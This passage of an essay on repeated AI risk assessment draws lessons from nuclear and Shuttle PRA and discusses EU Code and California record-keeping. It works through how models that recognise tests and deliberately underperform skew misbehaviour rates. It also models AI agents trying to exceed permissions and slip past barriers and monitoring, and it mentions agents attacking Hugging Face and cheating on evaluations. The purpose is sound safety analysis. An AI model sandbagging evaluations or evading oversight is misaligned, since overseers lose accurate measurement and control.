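The four expectations below are inferences from the reactor, Shuttle and laboratory cases and the short record of AI assessments. A few more years of AI assessments could prove any of them wrong.

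Ratings will probably move in steps after incidents. A word such as "low" covers a wide range of risk, so small pieces of evidence leave the rating unchanged until a serious incident forces a decision. Incidents also make developers look harder for dangers, as OpenAI did when it built a new test after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If the danger was already there, a sudden change in the rating will overstate the change in risk. Risk can also rise while the rating stays the same, as when a new foam process made the Shuttle more dangerous and nobody raised the estimate. The prediction that ratings move in steps is wrong if they rise gradually with test scores and hardly respond to incidents.

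Developers will discover many of a model's incidents only after releasing its successor. If discovery delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of two months, a developer that replaces a model after two months will know of 37 percent of the model's incidents on the day it is replaced, 77 percent two months later and 91 percent four months after replacement. The successor's assessment will therefore rest on an incomplete record of the earlier model. Legal deadlines don't help much with this delay, because under both the EU Code and California's law they run from when the developer learns of the incident.

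Fixing one failure will leave others that nobody has found or taken seriously, as NASA's repairs after Challenger did. Stelling and colleagues report that most AI companies score near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrate on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. The EU Code does ask for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, but a test that finds nothing is evidence only against the problems it could have detected.

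Developers will often release a new model before the risk estimate for the old one has settled. Anthropic, for example, released Opus 5.5 before METR published its review of Anthropic's August Risk Report. A popular model performs so many tasks that its developer can measure a common failure within days, if monitoring detects it. But rare failures, and those that depend on unusual circumstances, may not show up until the model has been retired.

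### Where the comparison with engineering fails

Engineers keep most of a reactor when they repair it, so the Surry plant of 1990 still had much in common with the plant of 1975, and its operating record remained relevant. A new AI model may come from a new training run, which makes its predecessor's good behaviour weaker evidence about it. That behaviour is still some evidence, because a developer is likely to reuse data and training methods from one model to the next, and so to carry over some of the faults.

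Replacement also has an advantage, because a developer that has kept an old model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can run that model again, whereas nobody can rebuild the Surry plant as it was in 1975 to retest it. To reproduce the system that people used, the developer would also need the old instructions, tools and safeguards.

A PRA of a power plant breaks the plant into components and combines their failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that analysts can't do this with a modern AI model, which has no pumps or valves with failure rates to combine. The paper adds that a model can find and exploit ways to fail that its designers had not considered. A fault tree lists only the failures that analysts thought of, and a model, unlike a pump, can find others.

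AI models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. The EU Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms. This can distort a comparison even when both models take the same test. Suppose that two models each misbehave in 5 percent of real tasks. The older one recognises a test 20 percent of the time and the newer one 80 percent, and both behave perfectly whenever they recognise one. Their measured rates of misbehaviour are

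5% × 0.8 = 4% for the older model

5% × 0.2 = 1% for the newer model.

Misbehaviour seems to have fallen by three quarters, although neither model is safer than the other. Running the old model on the new test does not remove this error. The developer would also need evidence from real use, gathered by monitoring that works equally well on both models.

### What to record

Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring, review and record-keeping out of their survey of open problems in AI risk management to keep it manageable, but later comparisons depend on these records. METR's (2025) outline for a company safety policy includes sections on updating reports and keeping records. The table lists four things a later analyst would need and what the EU Code already requires.

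| Record | Question it helps to answer | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A frozen copy of each test | Did the test change? | Developers keep a detailed description and the results for ten years |
| The old model's results on the new tests | Did the model change? | No explicit requirement |
| Incidents known by a stated date | Did the evidence change? | Incident reports give start and end dates, but need not give the date of discovery |
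| A reconciliation with the previous rating | Why did the rating change? | A log of changes when a developer updates a report, but not when it writes one for a new model |

A frozen test should include the tasks, prompts, tools, time limits, scoring rules and the full record of every run. The Code requires at least five random samples from each evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five are too few for rescoring, because if a model cheats in 10 percent of its runs, five random runs will contain no cheating 59 percent of the time. METR could calculate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under three different rules for cheating only because it had all the runs.

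The developer should keep part of the test private so that later models don't train on it. Even a private test eventually becomes so easy that it can't distinguish between strong models, as METR found with its shorter tasks. Before that happens, the developer can introduce a harder test and run the models being compared on both tests.

This requires keeping the old model in working order. The Code's list of documents to retain includes a description of the model's architecture but not its parameters. The Code's security rules apply until the developer publishes or securely deletes the parameters, so a developer could follow the Code and still be unable to run the model again. Storing a retired model safely costs money and creates another target for thieves, but a developer could limit both problems by keeping only the models on which it based a full assessment.

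The developer should record when each incident happened, when someone discovered it and which version of the model was involved. Each assessment should give the cut-off date after which it counted no new incidents. California law requires the state's reporting form to include the date of the incident, but does not mention the date of discovery. With both dates, a developer could measure how long it takes to discover incidents. For example, if it knew of ten incidents at the cut-off date and discovered six more from the same period over the following year, its first count included 10 of 16, or 63 percent. It could use that share to correct its next count. The developer should include near misses, because there will probably be too few serious incidents to show a pattern.

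Reconciling ratings is harder when they are words, because developers can't add up the effects of different changes. For each change in the model, safeguards, tests, evidence or rating rules, the developer can still say whether it pushed the rating up or down and whether the rating would have been the same without it. The new report could also rate the old model again using everything now known. The Code requires developers to describe how a new model differs from their others, but does not explicitly require them to explain how those differences affected the risk rating.

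Two other provisions of the Code could make these records more useful. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, and they may give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. They must also leave a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer that compares its old forecasts and ratings with what happened would have some basis for that margin. Analysts could estimate such a margin for the Shuttle from its long record, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

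### Should AI risk assessments contain numbers?

A few researchers have tried to apply PRA to AI, though Ziosi and colleagues still consider the use of established risk methods for frontier AI comparatively limited. In one of the more detailed attempts, by Wisakanto and colleagues, the assessor works through a model's capabilities, areas of knowledge, access to tools and other systems, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that item alone were as strong as it could plausibly be. The assessor then traces the steps from the model to the harm, estimates likelihood and severity, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

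The method covers many risks but analyses each in less depth. Wisakanto and colleagues defend this by arguing that a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. For repeated assessments, the written assumptions may be the most valuable part, because if two report cards differ, a reader can look for the assumption that changed.

One objection to numerical estimates is that they would imply more knowledge than anyone has. The 2012 estimate for the Kansas laboratory, for example, looked more precise than its inputs justified. Wisakanto and colleagues reply that assessors should use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of single probabilities. This works well for one estimate, but less well when a calculation combines several. Suppose that a harm requires five steps, and the assessor knows only that each step's probability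 lies in a band whose top is ten times its bottom. If the true values are spread evenly across their bands on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, the 90 percent range for the product spans a factor of about 130. If the errors could all be in the same direction, the range spans a factor of 100,000. Readers of a report card that shows only the final band would not see this difference.

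A developer that rates a risk as "low" is just as uncertain as one that gives a numerical range, but readers can't see how uncertain it is, and no later event can clearly show that the rating was wrong. The EU Code lets developers either use a label such as "moderate" or give a range of probabilities and a range of damage. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the policies relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

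Developers could estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe as California's law defines it, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The estimates would be very rough, but if developers used the same definition each time, they would at least concern the same event. Several teams could also assess one model separately, as the teams in the Ispra exercises did with reactors, to show how much estimates differ when the model hasn't changed.

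Ordinary PRA methods probably work best on the safeguards around a model, which analysts can take apart and test. Suppose that an AI agent tries to exceed its permissions in 100 of every million tasks. The barriers that should confine it fail 1 time in 100, and monitoring misses 1 escape in 10. The number of undetected escapes is

100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1 per million tasks,

or one a day if the agent performs ten million tasks a day. (The figures are invented.) The calculation assumes that the barriers and the monitoring fail independently. If the attempts that get past the barriers tend to be the most ingenious, monitoring might miss half of them, and there would be five undetected escapes a day.

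A new model could change all three inputs. It might try less often but be better at getting through the barriers and avoiding notice. A developer that measured only the number of attempts and carried over the old failure rates for its safeguards could report a lower risk when it had risen.
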